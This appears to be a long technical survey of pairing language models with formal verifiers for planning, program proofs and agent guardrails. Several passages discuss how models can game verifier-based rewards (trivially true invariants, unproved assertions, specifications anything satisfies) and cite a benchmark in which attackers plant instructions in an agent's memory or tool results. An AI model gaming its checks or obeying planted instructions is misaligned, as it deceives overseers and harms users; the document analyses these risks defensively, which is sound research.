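The critics were the benchmarks' own grading code, so the model could resubmit until its answer passed the same check used to score it. The experiment has no comparison with ten fresh attempts made without feedback, so the gain cannot all be attributed to feedback. Tests on calendar scheduling with the smaller GPT-4o-mini help separate the effect of feedback from that of repeated attempts. A bare rejection did consistently worse than a full list of faults, but naming only the first fault did about as well as the full list. The largest gain came from asking for several candidate schedules in every round, which raised the success rate from 61.6% to 87.4%.

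Gundawar and colleagues' guarantee that every returned solution is correct covers only what the critics check. In meeting planning, the task is to meet as many friends as possible, but the critic checks only that each meeting is feasible, so a schedule with a single feasible meeting would pass.

### From written steps to an automaton

VAL reads PDDL plans directly. Instructions in English need a conversion first, and the 2023 driving study by Yang and colleagues sets out how to do it:

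1. People list the propositions, which are yes-or-no facts such as "car from left", and the actions, such as "turn right".
2. From these they build the environment model M. It starts with one state for every combination of facts and keeps only the transitions that can really occur. A traffic light with the facts green, yellow and red has 2³ = 8 combinations, but only three of them belong to its cycle, so the other five drop out.
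3. The language model writes numbered instructions for the task.
4. A second prompt asks it to reword each instruction using only the listed propositions and actions.
5. The GLM2FSA algorithm turns each step into one state of the controller C, as in the road-crossing example.
6. A program combines M and C into a product automaton, M ⊗ C, whose states are pairs (p, q) of a street state p and a controller step q.
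7. NuSMV tests whether the product satisfies the rule Φ, written M ⊗ C ⊨ Φ.

The fourth step is the least reliable, because a wrong rewording changes what NuSMV checks. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and hope that training will reduce it.

### A right turn, before and after correction

For the task "turn right at the traffic light", the untrained model's instructions became a controller with five steps:

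| State | Step |
|---|---|
| q₁ | Observe the traffic light |
| q₂ | If it is green, go straight |
| q₃ | Look for a car from the left |
| q₄ | If there is none, look for a pedestrian at the right |
| q₅ | If there is none, turn right |

If a car arrives from the left while the controller is checking for pedestrians, the controller still turns right, which breaks the rule □(car from left ∨ pedestrian at right → ¬turn right). NuSMV's counterexample was the sequence (p₀, q₃), (p₄, q₄), (p₁, q₅). In the last pair, street state p₁ has a red light and a car from the left, but the controller's step q₅ checks only for a pedestrian.

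Each test in this controller is reasonable, but the result of the first is out of date by the time the car turns. The corrected controller observes the light, checks for another car and a pedestrian at the same time, and turns only if neither is there. Another car can no longer arrive unnoticed between the two tests, and the controller satisfied every rule when checked with NuSMV.

The corrected instructions do not make the turn depend on a green light. None of the five rules the paper discusses in detail requires this, since the rule about green lights covers only driving straight.

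Yang and colleagues trained the language model on verdicts for many controllers and then asked it for new instructions. They did not show it the counterexample.

### Training on a verifier's verdicts

The training method was direct preference optimisation, which takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more likely. The program chose the preferred answer, which people usually do. It built a controller from each answer and preferred the answer whose controller satisfied more of the 15 traffic rules. With m answers to each of N tasks, the method produces up to N · m(m − 1)/2 pairs without human labelling, though people still had to supply the rules and the environment model.

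Training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on about 3,000 pairs raised the share of rules that its controllers satisfied from 60% to about 90%. The trained model's controllers also satisfied more rules on tasks held out from training, and they broke the rules less often in Carla, a driving simulator.

These percentages count rules, so they do not give the share of controllers that are safe to use. The ranking also treats all rules as equally important, so a controller that breaks only the rule about pedestrians ranks above one that breaks two minor rules. A car that always stops would satisfy all five rules discussed in detail, because none of them requires the car to make progress.

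A follow-up from the same group, *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (Yang, Ward and colleagues, 2024), removes the rewording step. GPT-4o-mini writes short programs that call a robot's own functions, and an algorithm converts each program's syntax directly into an automaton. The environment model allows any combination of observations to follow any other, so it cannot leave out an event that the robot can observe.

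One rule for an outdoor robot was that it must not drive in the step after it sees a pedestrian. A generated program stopped for a pedestrian and then drove on without looking again. The model checker found a counterexample in which a second pedestrian appears. The program's mistake is the same kind as in the right turn.

The researchers then trained the model on 100 programs that had passed the check. On tasks for the original robot, the probability of satisfying each rule rose by more than 50 percent, to nearly 100 percent. On tasks for other robots, it rose by an average of 30 percent. For the original robot, a single worked example in the prompt did as well as the training. One of the three training rules, as printed, forbids stopping at a stop sign when no car or pedestrian is present. This is presumably a misplaced negation, but a model checker would enforce the rule as written.

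The other robots had rules much like those in training. Transfer was far worse in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 40,000 examples from ten PDDL planning domains. The model wrote valid plans for 82.9% of new problems in those domains and for none of the 500 problems in two unfamiliar ones. One variant used VAL's verdicts as the reward for reinforcement learning. Its performance levelled off after half as many passes through the data as in ordinary training, but it still solved none of the problems in the unfamiliar domains.

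### Joining verified plans

A robot's task may consist of several shorter ones, such as driving straight, turning left and driving on. Checking the parts takes less computation than checking the whole, so Yang and colleagues (2024) study when verified plans can run one after another without a new check.

Their theorem covers safety properties, which are rules whose violation always shows within a finite number of steps. A bad prefix is the beginning of a run that has already broken such a rule. "Eventually reach the goal" is not a safety property. The theorem has two conditions:

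1. Each plan satisfies the rule on its own.
2. The step from the end of one plan to the start of the next never turns a good beginning into a bad prefix.

The second condition is necessary because two plans can each follow the rule alone but break it when one runs after the other. For example, one plan might end when the robot sees a pedestrian, and the next might begin by driving.

The theorem is correct for rules that concern a single step or two neighbouring steps, as all the robot rules in the paper do, but it is false for safety properties in general. Suppose a nursing robot must give a medicine at most once, and each of two plans gives one dose halfway through. Both plans satisfy the rule, and nothing happens where they join, so both conditions of the theorem hold, but the combined plan gives two doses. The proof covers violations within either plan and at the join, but not those that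 depend on events within both plans. Rules that depend on more than two neighbouring steps, such as limits on doses, spending or battery use, therefore require checking the whole plan.

### Whether language models can plan

Kambhampati and colleagues based their scepticism partly on test results. On average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans could run without error and reach the goal. Disguising the names of actions and objects lowered the success rate further, although it does not change the problem or affect a classical planner, a program that searches for plans using the formal description. The researchers concluded that the models were probably retrieving approximate plans from their training text. GPT-4 was also poor at checking its own work. When it had to colour a graph so that no two connected points shared a colour, criticising its own answers made the results worse because it failed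 to recognise correct colourings and replaced them.

They also argued on theoretical grounds that a language model cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own, because it takes the same time to produce each token whether the question is easy or hard.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, repeated the test with stronger models and much harder problems. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The block puzzles had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench, a common earlier benchmark. Each language model had one attempt per task and no tools, and VAL checked every plan. The classical planners, which included two winners from that competition, had 30 minutes per task on one processor core. The table gives the number of tasks solved, out of 360:

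| Solver | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| *Classical planners* | | |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| *Language models* | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

With ordinary names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than any of the classical planners. When the names were random strings, it solved nearly as many as the best planner. Retrieval does not explain this well. Gemini's reasoning text shows that it often recognised four of the eight renamed domains from their structure but never recognised the other four. In those four domains, it still solved only seven fewer tasks in total than with ordinary names.

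The argument about constant time does not apply to these models either, because they write out long reasoning before they answer and so can use more computation on harder problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro used substantially more reasoning tokens on the tasks with random names, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536.

The strongest language models since 2024 can plan, although the claim that language models cannot was a fair summary of the 2024 evidence. Classical planners still have large advantages. The classical planner LAMA solved 34 of the 45 tasks about planetary rovers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16. Classical planners often finish within seconds on one core, while the language models need clusters of specialised processors. The comparison accepted any valid plan, and Corrêa and colleagues expect classical planners to keep a decisive lead where the task is to find the shortest plan.

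Kambhampati and colleagues conceded in 2024 that a classical planner can be far more efficient on problems it can handle. *SokoBench* (2026) uses such a planner, although it calls its set-up LLM-Modulo. A language model writes the formal description of a Sokoban puzzle, in which a player pushes boxes around a grid, and the planner finds the solution. The system stops after three failed attempts, and it was considerably slower than letting the model reason alone.

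### What an external check still adds

Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks, or 32%. When a classical planner fails, it runs out of time or memory and returns nothing, but a language model can return an invalid plan that looks much like a valid one. The user therefore needs VAL to identify the 245 valid plans, which are certain to work if the description of the actions is right.

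The check matters more when an agent acts as it goes along, because it may be unable to undo a bad action. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) tested four models on tasks given in English, each with a hidden PDDL description. In one condition, the model wrote a whole plan. In the other, it acted through tools that either changed the world or only reported its state, and the attempt ended at the first action whose preconditions did not hold.

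The best combination of model and prompting method solved 78% of the solvable tasks by writing a whole plan, but no combination solved more than 40% by acting. Acting should be no harder, since an agent with enough steps can write the whole plan first and then carry it out. The agents changed the world far more often than they inspected it, and most failures came from attempting an action whose conditions did not hold. They also recognised impossible tasks less than 10% of the time. Some of the models were older and smaller, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so current systems would probably do better.

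A validator placed between the agent and the world could block such an action. The agent would still have to find a better one, but it could do so from an undamaged state.

An external check adds much less when the language model also writes everything that the verifier reads. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, asked models to judge whether plans from a simplified version of PlanBench were valid. In one condition, the model translated the plan and its goal into NuSMV's language, and NuSMV gave the verdict. In the other, the model simply gave its own opinion:

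| Model and method | Unusable output | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with NuSMV | 34.6% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 with NuSMV | 6.9% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5 alone | 0% | 99.6% |

Both models did better without the model checker. If the unusable translations count as failures, GPT-5 with NuSMV gave the right verdict on about 89% of plans. It erred mostly by rejecting valid plans. When it accepted a plan, it was right 99.4% of the time, compared with 99.7% for GPT-5 alone. In several cases, however, the translation passed without fully capturing the original plan, so a correct verdict was not always based on a proof about that plan.

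GPT-5 could easily judge these plans on its own, so the model checker could add little, and the translation added a source of error. VAL avoids translation errors when it reads the plan as the language model wrote it and uses an action description that people prepared and checked beforehand.

### Revising a program that makes the plans

Plans don't need to be checked separately if the program that produces them can produce only valid ones. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) had a language model write one Python program per domain, called a policy, which chooses the next action in any state. Ordinary code around the policy lists the actions whose conditions currently hold, and picks one of them at random if the policy chooses anything else. The code returns a plan only if the plan reaches the goal, so every plan it returns is valid under the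 PDDL description. The policy may still never reach the goal.

The code that lists the permitted actions partly serves as a validator while the plan is being built, although Chen and colleagues describe the method as planning without an external verifier.

Counterexamples also help with the remaining problem of making such a program reach the goal quickly. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro write heuristics, which are functions that estimate each state's distance from the goal. Hill climbing, the simplest way to use a heuristic, always moves to a state with a lower estimate. It is fast because it never goes back, but it gets stuck in any state where no move lowers the estimate.

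The researchers therefore wanted heuristics that are "direct", meaning that hill climbing can never get stuck, whichever improving moves it chooses. To test for this, a checker follows the improving moves from the starting state of each training task. If it finds a state with no improving move, it stops and sends that state to the language model, along with the heuristic values of the state and all its possible successors.

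One of their examples has four blocks, with b₁ on b₂ and b₃ on b₄, and the goal is to swap b₁ and b₃. The first heuristic counted two moves for each misplaced block, subtracted one if the robot arm was holding a block, and added two for certain deadlocks. At the start, it gave

h = 2 × 2 = 4

The only possible moves are to pick up b₁ or b₃. After either move, the heuristic noticed that the held block's destination was still covered, which it counted as a deadlock:

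h = 2 × 2 − 1 + 2 = 5

Both moves therefore seemed to lead away from the goal, and hill climbing got stuck at the first step. The final heuristic also detects that b₁ and b₃ block each other before the arm picks anything up. Its value is 6 at the start and 5 after either move, so hill climbing can proceed.

Across ten domains, this loop needed an average of 3.4 candidate heuristics per domain, while the comparison method generated 25 candidates independently and kept the best. Checking took about 11 minutes per domain; the original study of the comparison method reported 206 hours of processor time. On 900 larger test tasks, the direct heuristics solved an average of 623 with hill climbing alone, while the comparison method solved 573 with a more thorough search that can go back and try other routes.

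Pereira and colleagues also ran their loop with less informative feedback, giving the model only the task it had failed to solve and the number of states the search had explored. The resulting heuristics solved 573 tasks with the thorough search and 412 with hill climbing. Since the model and the loop were the same, this is good evidence that the property and its counterexamples caused the difference in results. The advantage does not hold in every domain. In Blocks World, the comparison method's heuristic solved all 90 tasks with hill climbing, while the direct heuristics solved an average of 77.

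The check covers only the training tasks, and a task counts as passed if the checker finds no fault within 30 seconds. A heuristic can therefore pass without being direct even on the training tasks. Hill climbing got stuck in only one of 2,700 test runs, and the other failed runs ran out of time. Showing that a heuristic is direct for every task in a domain would require a proof about the Python program itself, which Pereira and colleagues leave to future work.

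## Revising programs and their proofs

A language model can help produce a verified program in two ways. In annotation repair, the model receives correct code with its contract and writes only the loop invariants, assertions and other annotations the verifier needs. In verified code generation, it receives only the contract and writes both the code and the annotations.

For the `Find` method, annotation repair would start from the finished loop without its two invariant lines, while code generation would start from the three postconditions and an empty body.

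### Assembling an invariant from guesses

*Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification* (Kamath, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) describes Loopy, an early tool in which GPT-4 proposed loop invariants for C programs and Frama-C checked them. GPT-4 often produced all the parts of a correct invariant, but they were spread across several answers and mixed with wrong guesses.

In one example, a counter x starts at 0 and n is positive. In each round, if the variable input is not zero, x goes up by one and the loop stops once x reaches n. Then input takes a new, arbitrary value. The verifier has to prove that x = n when the loop stops, which requires showing that x < n at the start of every round.

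Most of GPT-4's answers contained 0 ≤ x and x ≤ n, which are true but allow a round to start with x = n and end with x = n + 1. Some answers added "if input = 0 then x < n", which still allows this when input is not zero. Others added "if input ≠ 0 then x < n". That condition fails the check by itself, because a round could start with input = 0 and x = n and end with a new, nonzero input. Together, the two additions give x < n whatever the input is.

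Loopy therefore pools the guesses from all the answers and runs an older algorithm called Houdini on the pool:

1. Frama-C checks all the candidates at once.
2. If any have syntax errors, Houdini removes those. Otherwise it removes every candidate that Frama-C cannot prove at the start of the loop, or cannot prove to survive a round that begins with all the current candidates true.
3. The check runs again, because the remaining candidates may have relied on one that is now gone.
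4. The algorithm succeeds when Frama-C proves the program. It fails when no candidate is left to remove and the program is still unproved.

A pool of 20 candidates has about a million subsets, but Houdini needs at most about 20 checks because each check removes at least one candidate. The remaining candidates form the largest subset that holds jointly. A wrong candidate adds some checking time but does no other harm.

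Kamath and colleagues asked GPT-4 for loop invariants for 469 C programs, each with a single loop, and collected 15 answers per program. For 293 programs, at least one answer was a complete invariant. Pooling each program's answers and running Houdini on them raised the total to 383. Replacing seven of the 15 answers with repair attempts, in which GPT-4 saw Frama-C's error messages, raised it to 398. The gain from feedback is small, but the comparison is fair because the number of model calls stayed the same.

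Ultimate Automizer, a conventional verification tool with no language model, solved 430 of these programs. It took 23 seconds on average, compared with 186 seconds for Loopy. The two tools failed on different programs, and together they solved 461. Of 169 programs with arrays or pointers, Loopy solved 127 and Ultimate Automizer solved only 12.

Houdini works because an invariant is a list of separate conditions, and removing one does not change the meaning of the others. Lines of code depend on each other, so a model that also writes the code has to revise the whole program.

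### An agent that works against a live verifier

Ma and colleagues trained models for both jobs by reinforcement learning. The model works as an agent for up to 20 turns and takes one action per turn:

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Verify | Runs the verifier and returns the category, location and message of each unproved obligation |
| Execute | Runs the program on an input of the agent's choice |
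| Audit | Checks that the specification is unchanged and that the proof does not assume what it should prove |
| Submit | Records the program as an answer and returns its score and the diagnostics |
| Ask for proof assistance | Has a second model rewrite the annotations (code generation only) |

The agent can submit any number of times, and its best submission counts. Ordinary code computes the score from the verifier's output, so the agent cannot raise its score by stating that its program is correct.

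### Partial credit for partial proofs

A pass-or-fail verdict is a poor training signal when almost every attempt fails. The training method runs several episodes on the same task, eight for the largest model, and compares their rewards. It makes outputs from episodes with above-average rewards more likely and outputs from those with below-average rewards less likely. If all the episodes fail and receive 0, the model has no difference in reward to learn from.

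The reward therefore uses the obligation ratio Ω, a weighted share of the proof obligations that the submission meets:

Ω = Σ w_c · r_c / Σ w_c, where r_c = max(0, N_c − e_c) / N_c

Here c is a category of obligation, N_c is the number of obligations of that category in the task, e_c is the number that the verifier reports as failed, and w_c is a weight. Both sums leave out categories with no obligations. The weights depend on the job:

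| Category | Code generation | Annotation repair |
|---|---|---|
| Postconditions | 1 | 0.5 |
| Preconditions at calls | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Safety | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Loop invariants | 0.25 | 1 |
| Termination | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The environment counts the obligations before the model writes anything. If it counted them in the submitted program, the model could raise its score by adding invariants consisting only of "true", which are always provable.

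One logged episode concerns a method that determines whether a key occurs exactly once in an array. The code keeps a running count of the key and sets a flag `b` to true whenever the count is 1. The model's first annotations included the invariant that the count never exceeds 1, which is false if the key occurs twice. Dafny reported that it could not prove the postcondition or this invariant. The logged score fits a task with one postcondition and two loop-invariant obligations:

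Ω = (0.5 × 0 + 1 × ½) / (0.5 + 1) = 0.33

The model then replaced the false bound with the correct relation, that `b` is true exactly when the count is 1. Only the postcondition remained unproved, and the ratio rose to (0.5 × 0 + 1 × 1) / 1.5 = 0.67. On the third attempt, the model added an assertion that the count covers the whole array. Dafny could prove the postcondition from this assertion but could not prove the assertion itself, so it still rejected the program. The ratio nevertheless rose to 1.0 because the fixed counts do not include assertions that the model adds. On the fourth attempt, the model stated that the visited part of the array was now the entire array, and Dafny accepted the proof.

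Even a false assertion could produce a ratio of 1.0, so that ratio is not a proof, and a verified submission earns a separate bonus of 2. A verified submission with nothing missing scores 3, while an honest partial proof scores at most 1. A submission that fails the audit scores lower than both.

### Hidden probes and a proof specialist

The contract does not list the intermediate facts that a proof needs. For annotation repair, Ma and colleagues take those facts from a reference proof. Each reference annotation becomes a hidden probe, which the environment inserts as an assertion at the same place in the submitted program. The verifier checks whether the model's own annotations are strong enough to prove it. In `Find`, for example, annotations that establish only that `i` stays within bounds would fail a probe asserting that no earlier position holds `x`.

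The probe has to be an assertion, not an extra invariant. When a verifier checks that an invariant survives a round, it assumes that all the invariants held at the start of that round, so an extra invariant would help to prove itself. In a test on programs whose only annotations had no content, most probes passed when inserted as invariants, but only about a third as many passed when inserted as assertions.

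The environment also drops any probe that the verifier can prove without annotations. This removes about two thirds of the reference annotations in DafnyBench and leaves most of its tasks with no probes, so the probes matter mainly on the harder tasks. Code generation has no probes because it has no reference proof.

A model trained to repair annotations can also help with code generation. The researchers first train the model on repair alone, then freeze its weights. Whenever the code-writing agent submits a program, the repair model strips out the annotations and writes its own. The environment scores both versions and keeps the higher score, so bad annotations from the repair model cannot lower the agent's reward.

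In 165 of 1,589 held-out episodes on DafnyBench, the agent's program verified only with the specialist's annotations. The agent wrote about seven lines of proof per program with or without the specialist, so it did not come to rely on this help.

### Results on DafnyBench and SWE-Proof

Each of the 500 Python issues in SWE-Proof comes with a Nagini program, separate from the project's own code, that models the behaviour a fix should produce. All 500 serve for code generation and 257 for annotation repair, because in the others Nagini needs no annotations. The main model had 35 billion parameters. The table gives the share of held-out tasks that it verified, with Claude Opus 4.7 for comparison:

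| Task | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, annotation repair | 67.4% | 76.7% | 95.4% |
| DafnyBench, code generation | 66.1% | 93.5% | 97.6% |
| SWE-Proof, annotation repair | 3.1% | 68.8% | not reported |
| SWE-Proof, code generation | 56.3% | 100% | 97.3% |

After training, the model did better when it wrote both the code and the proof than in repair, where it had to prove someone else's code, possibly because it could choose code it knew how to prove. Claude Opus 4.7 did well at both tasks, which suggests that the trained model's remaining weakness was in writing proofs.

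The results after training are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best version of each model by its score on the held-out tasks. The SWE-Proof success rates also don't match the stated task counts. The paper gives 109 held-out tasks for code generation and 58 for repair, but no whole number of successes out of 109 gives 56.3%, and none out of 58 gives 3.1% or 68.8%. All four rates are multiples of 1/32, so this evaluation probably covered 32 or 64 tasks. With so few tasks, the difference between 100% and Claude's 97.3% means little.

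The comparison of training signals on DafnyBench is more informative:

| Training signal | Annotation repair | Code generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Imitation of reference proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Reward with partial credit | 76.7% | 93.5% |

On code generation, training with partial credit produced 116 verified programs out of 124 (93.5%), compared with 88 (71.0%) for the pass-or-fail reward. Both runs used a proof specialist, but the model trained on partial credit reached 88.7% even without one, so the specialist does not explain the gap. The pass-or-fail reward also lacked the penalties for cheating, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from partial credit alone. On annotation repair, the results differed by only two tasks.

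Training the model to imitate finished proofs made it worse than it was before training. Ma and colleagues suggest that a finished proof gives an example of success but doesn't show what to try when the current attempt fails.

Their model did learn to recover from failure. When its first submission failed on held-out SWE-Proof code generation tasks, it still ended with a verified program in 27.6% of episodes early in training and 89.3% late in training. On DafnyBench, this share rose from 38.2% to 53.7%. In Tan's experiment, a model of similar size almost never recovered. Tan's reward shrank with every attempt and gave no credit for partial progress, while this model's reward was based on its best submission, however many it made. That may explain the contrast, but the two studies also differ in their tasks, the number of attempts and the use of a specialist.

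Training the model only on Dafny also raised its success rate at writing verified Rust programs in Verus, an unfamiliar language, from 17.2% to 36.6%.

### From a verified model to a repository patch

On SWE-Proof, Nagini checks a program that stands in for the relevant part of the project and averages about 146 lines. It doesn't check the project's own code, so the 100% result is not the share of issues that the model fixed.

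In a further experiment, Ma and colleagues asked the agent for both a Nagini program with its proof and a patch to the real code. The agent received the issue report and a command line in the unrepaired project, and had 24 turns to submit both. The project's own tests for the issue, which the agent could not see, determined whether the patch resolved it. The reward for the patch was the share of failing tests it fixed, minus the share of passing tests it broke, plus a bonus of 3 for a complete fix.

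The share of the 109 held-out issues that were resolved rose from 59.6% (65 issues) to 72.5% (79 issues). The 72.5% is the highest of eight evaluations during training, each with a standard error of about four percentage points. The upward trend over all eight is clearer evidence of improvement than that single result.

In the same evaluation, the agent produced a verified Nagini program for 95 issues. For at least 16 issues, then, the proof succeeded and the patch failed. Several things can go wrong between the two:

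- No tool compares the Nagini program with the patch. The agent writes the same intended behaviour twice, in two places, and may get it right only once. The reward takes the best submission of each separately, so they need not even come from the same point in the episode.
- The Nagini program replaces other parts of the project with simplified helper functions and axioms, which are statements that the verifier accepts without proof. If the real code behaves differently, the proof does not apply to it.
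- A patch can produce the right behaviour for the issue and break something elsewhere that the Nagini program leaves out.

Closing this gap would take a verifier that reads the project's own code, or a checked translation from the verified program into the patch.

The experiment also does not show that writing a proof helps an agent fix the code. Without the specialist, the share of resolved issues began at 62.4% and ended at 63.3%, with no significant trend. But the experiment included no runs in which agents were asked for the patch alone, so it lacks the comparison that would settle the question.

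### Self-play through verification

Training of this kind needs many specifications, and people have written few. Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, let a language model write more of them. Their method is a form of self-play, in which a system generates its own practice problems. It repeats five steps:

1. A solver model attempts every specification in the collection ten times, and Verus checks each attempt.
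2. The researchers fine-tune the original model on the accepted programs, using at most one per specification. The result is the next solver.
3. The share of accepted attempts gives each specification a label. It is easy from 80% upwards, medium from 20%, hard below that, and impossible at zero.
4. A proposer model sees twelve labelled specifications and writes new ones of a requested difficulty.
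5. A program removes duplicates and specifications that do not compile, and the rest join the collection.

The solver learns only from accepted programs because Verus sometimes rejects a correct one. A method that penalized rejected attempts would sometimes train the model away from correct code. The partial-credit reward carries that risk because it ranks failed attempts against each other.

The experiments used a small model with 3 billion parameters and began with 274 specifications translated from Dafny. The table gives the success rate of a single attempt on two other collections:

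| Training | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original specifications only | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| With self-play | 25.3% | 16.2% |
| With self-play but without checking the solutions | 11.3% | 7.8% |

Without the verifier, the gain from the new specifications disappeared on MBPP, and the model became worse on HumanEval. The difficulty labels mattered much less. The proposer controlled difficulty only loosely. The solver succeeded in 55% of attempts at specifications meant to be easy and 36% of attempts at those meant to be hard. Raising the number of new specifications per round from 4,000 to 32,000 increased the success rate on the original collection from 59.5% to 74.3%, although the model had trained on the specifications in that collection, without human-written solutions.

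A new specification only has to be unique and compile. A specification that almost any program satisfies would pass this test, and its solutions would enter the training data as correct.

### A proved policy in front of an agent

The programs so far compute a result. A program can also decide what an agent may do. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, start from a safety request in plain language, such as a ban on sending emails outside the company. VeriGuard turns it into a Python function that allows or denies each action:

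1. A language model writes the policy function and, separately, a list of logical constraints that the function must satisfy.
2. The model looks for ambiguities in the request. The user resolves them, or the model picks the most plausible reading.
3. The model writes tests and revises the function until it passes them.
4. The model turns the constraints into a contract, and Nagini tries to prove {C_pre} p {C_post}, where p is the policy function. If the proof fails, the error goes back to the model, which revises the function or the constraints.
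5. Before each action of the agent, a language model extracts the function's arguments, such as the list of recipients, from the agent's input and output. The function then returns its decision.

If the function denies an action, the system can end the task, block the action, stop only the offending tool call, or tell the agent which rule it broke and ask for a new plan. The best combination stopped the tool call and asked for a new plan.

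The main evaluation used Agent Security Bench, where attackers plant malicious instructions in an agent's prompt, memory or tool results. The researchers compared VeriGuard with a simpler guardrail, a language model that directly judges whether an action complies with the policy. Both reduced the success rate of attacks from about half to zero, so they differed only in how many of the original tasks the agents still completed:

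| Agent's model | No defence | Guardrail | VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.1% | 40.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.7% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.1% | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.0% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

These figures provide little evidence of the proof's value. When Miculicich and colleagues added the components one at a time, the first draft of the policy reduced the attack success rate from 53.5% to about 10%, and the rate reached zero before they added the proof step. How VeriGuard intervened had a large effect on task completion. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it completed 44.6% of tasks when it only stopped tool calls, close to the guardrail's result, and 63.3% when it also requested a new plan.

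VeriGuard made the right decision every time on a second benchmark, where an agent answers questions about hospital databases and must respect each user's access rights. Its accuracy was between 95% and 97% on a third, which has rules about who may do what on websites. A competing system without proofs reached 98.4% on that benchmark.

The proof covers only the policy function. If the language model in step 5 misses one recipient of an email, a verified function can approve a message it should have blocked. The model also writes the constraints, and step 4 allows it to change them when a proof fails. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to check by hand that the constraints match the intention.

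### Contracts around model calls

A verifier cannot prove much about an agent that calls a language model, because the model's output could be anything. Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, get around this by putting every model call inside a wrapper with its own contract:

1. The wrapper builds a prompt from the inputs and calls the model.
2. A program checks the output against the contract and returns it if it passes.
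3. If it fails, the wrapper adds the output and the violated conditions to the next prompt. It makes up to five attempts.
4. If all five fail, the wrapper runs a fallback, a short program without any model calls that Dafny has already proved to satisfy the contract.

The wrapper returns either a value that passed the check or one from the fallback. The contract therefore holds whatever the model outputs, even after further training. When Dafny verifies the rest of the agent, it can treat the call like any other function with a known contract.

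SEVerA builds the whole agent in four stages. A planning model first proposes wrappers with contracts and fallbacks, then writes an agent program that uses them. Dafny checks the program against the user's specification and returns any errors for revision. Finally, SEVerA trains the models inside the wrappers, where they allow it, to improve their performance on the task. The system repeats this cycle and keeps the verified agent that performs best.

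A small problem from the paper, recovering the formula √(1.23 · x) from noisy data, has the same structure. For x ≥ 0, the answer must be at least x^0.8 when x ≤ 1 and at least √x when x ≥ 1. The planner first proposed a · x + b, with a and b between 0 and 1. Dafny rejected it because a = b = 0 violates the conditions. The planner then proposed a · x^d, with a between 1 and 1.5 and d between 0.5 and 0.8. Every choice of a and d in those ranges satisfies both conditions, and Dafny proved this before any fitting. The wrapper forces the output of a small neural network into each range, so training could adjust the network freely. Training produced a = 1.11 and d = 0.503, very close to the true formula.

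For annotation repair, the contract requires the output to be a valid Dafny program that differs from the input only in its annotations. The fallback returns the input unchanged, which satisfies the contract but normally leaves the program unproved. The contract therefore prevents the agent from damaging the program but doesn't guarantee a proof. On DafnyBench, SEVerA with Claude Sonnet 4.5 verified 89.1% of the programs and changed only annotations throughout. The same model alone verified 68.7% under the same restriction, and 10.3% of its outputs broke the contract.

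On another collection of Dafny programs, SEVerA verified 97.0% with the feedback in step 3 and 88.8% when each of the five attempts started afresh. Li and Li found no benefit from such feedback for two smaller models.

Banerjee and colleagues also tested customer-service agents on τ²-bench, where an agent handles requests from shop customers and airline passengers. The specification required every tool call to follow the company's rules, for instance on refunds. All the agents used Qwen3-8B, a small model. Agent-C is a hand-built agent that checks each call against the same rules:

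| Agent | Retail: completed | Retail: broke a rule | Airline: completed | Airline: broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 11.3% | 76.3% | 13.2% | 68.4% |
| Agent-C | 42.2% | 0% | 39.4% | 0% |
| SEVerA without the specification | 49.4% | 10.3% | 44.7% | 25.5% |
| SEVerA | 53.6% | 0% | 52.6% | 0% |

Adding the specification removed the violations and raised the completion rate. The researchers think this is because the search can no longer select agents that take forbidden shortcuts. The airline test was small. The reported rates are consistent with a set of 38 requests, of which SEVerA would have completed 20 and Agent-C 15.

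The fallback produced the final output in 15.6% of the retail cases and 21.6% of the airline cases. It completed only about 5% of requests when used alone, so most of these cases were probably safe failures.

SEVerA's guarantee of zero violations depends on parts that it does not verify. The user supplies the rule checker and the axioms about library functions, and a translator converts the verified Dafny program into the Python code that runs. The rule checker comes from Agent-C, so a mistake in the checker's version of the refund policy would affect both agents.

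## Finding and repairing task specifications that cannot be met

Revising a plan or program is no help if nothing could meet its specification. Suppose a robot in a hall has to reach the kitchen and must never enter the corridor:

◇kitchen ∧ □¬corridor

The corridor is the only route to the kitchen, so every controller fails, however often a language model revises it. The task itself has to change, and there are several ways to change it:

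| Repair | Revised task |
|---|---|
| Drop the goal | Never enter the corridor |
| Drop the restriction | Reach the kitchen |
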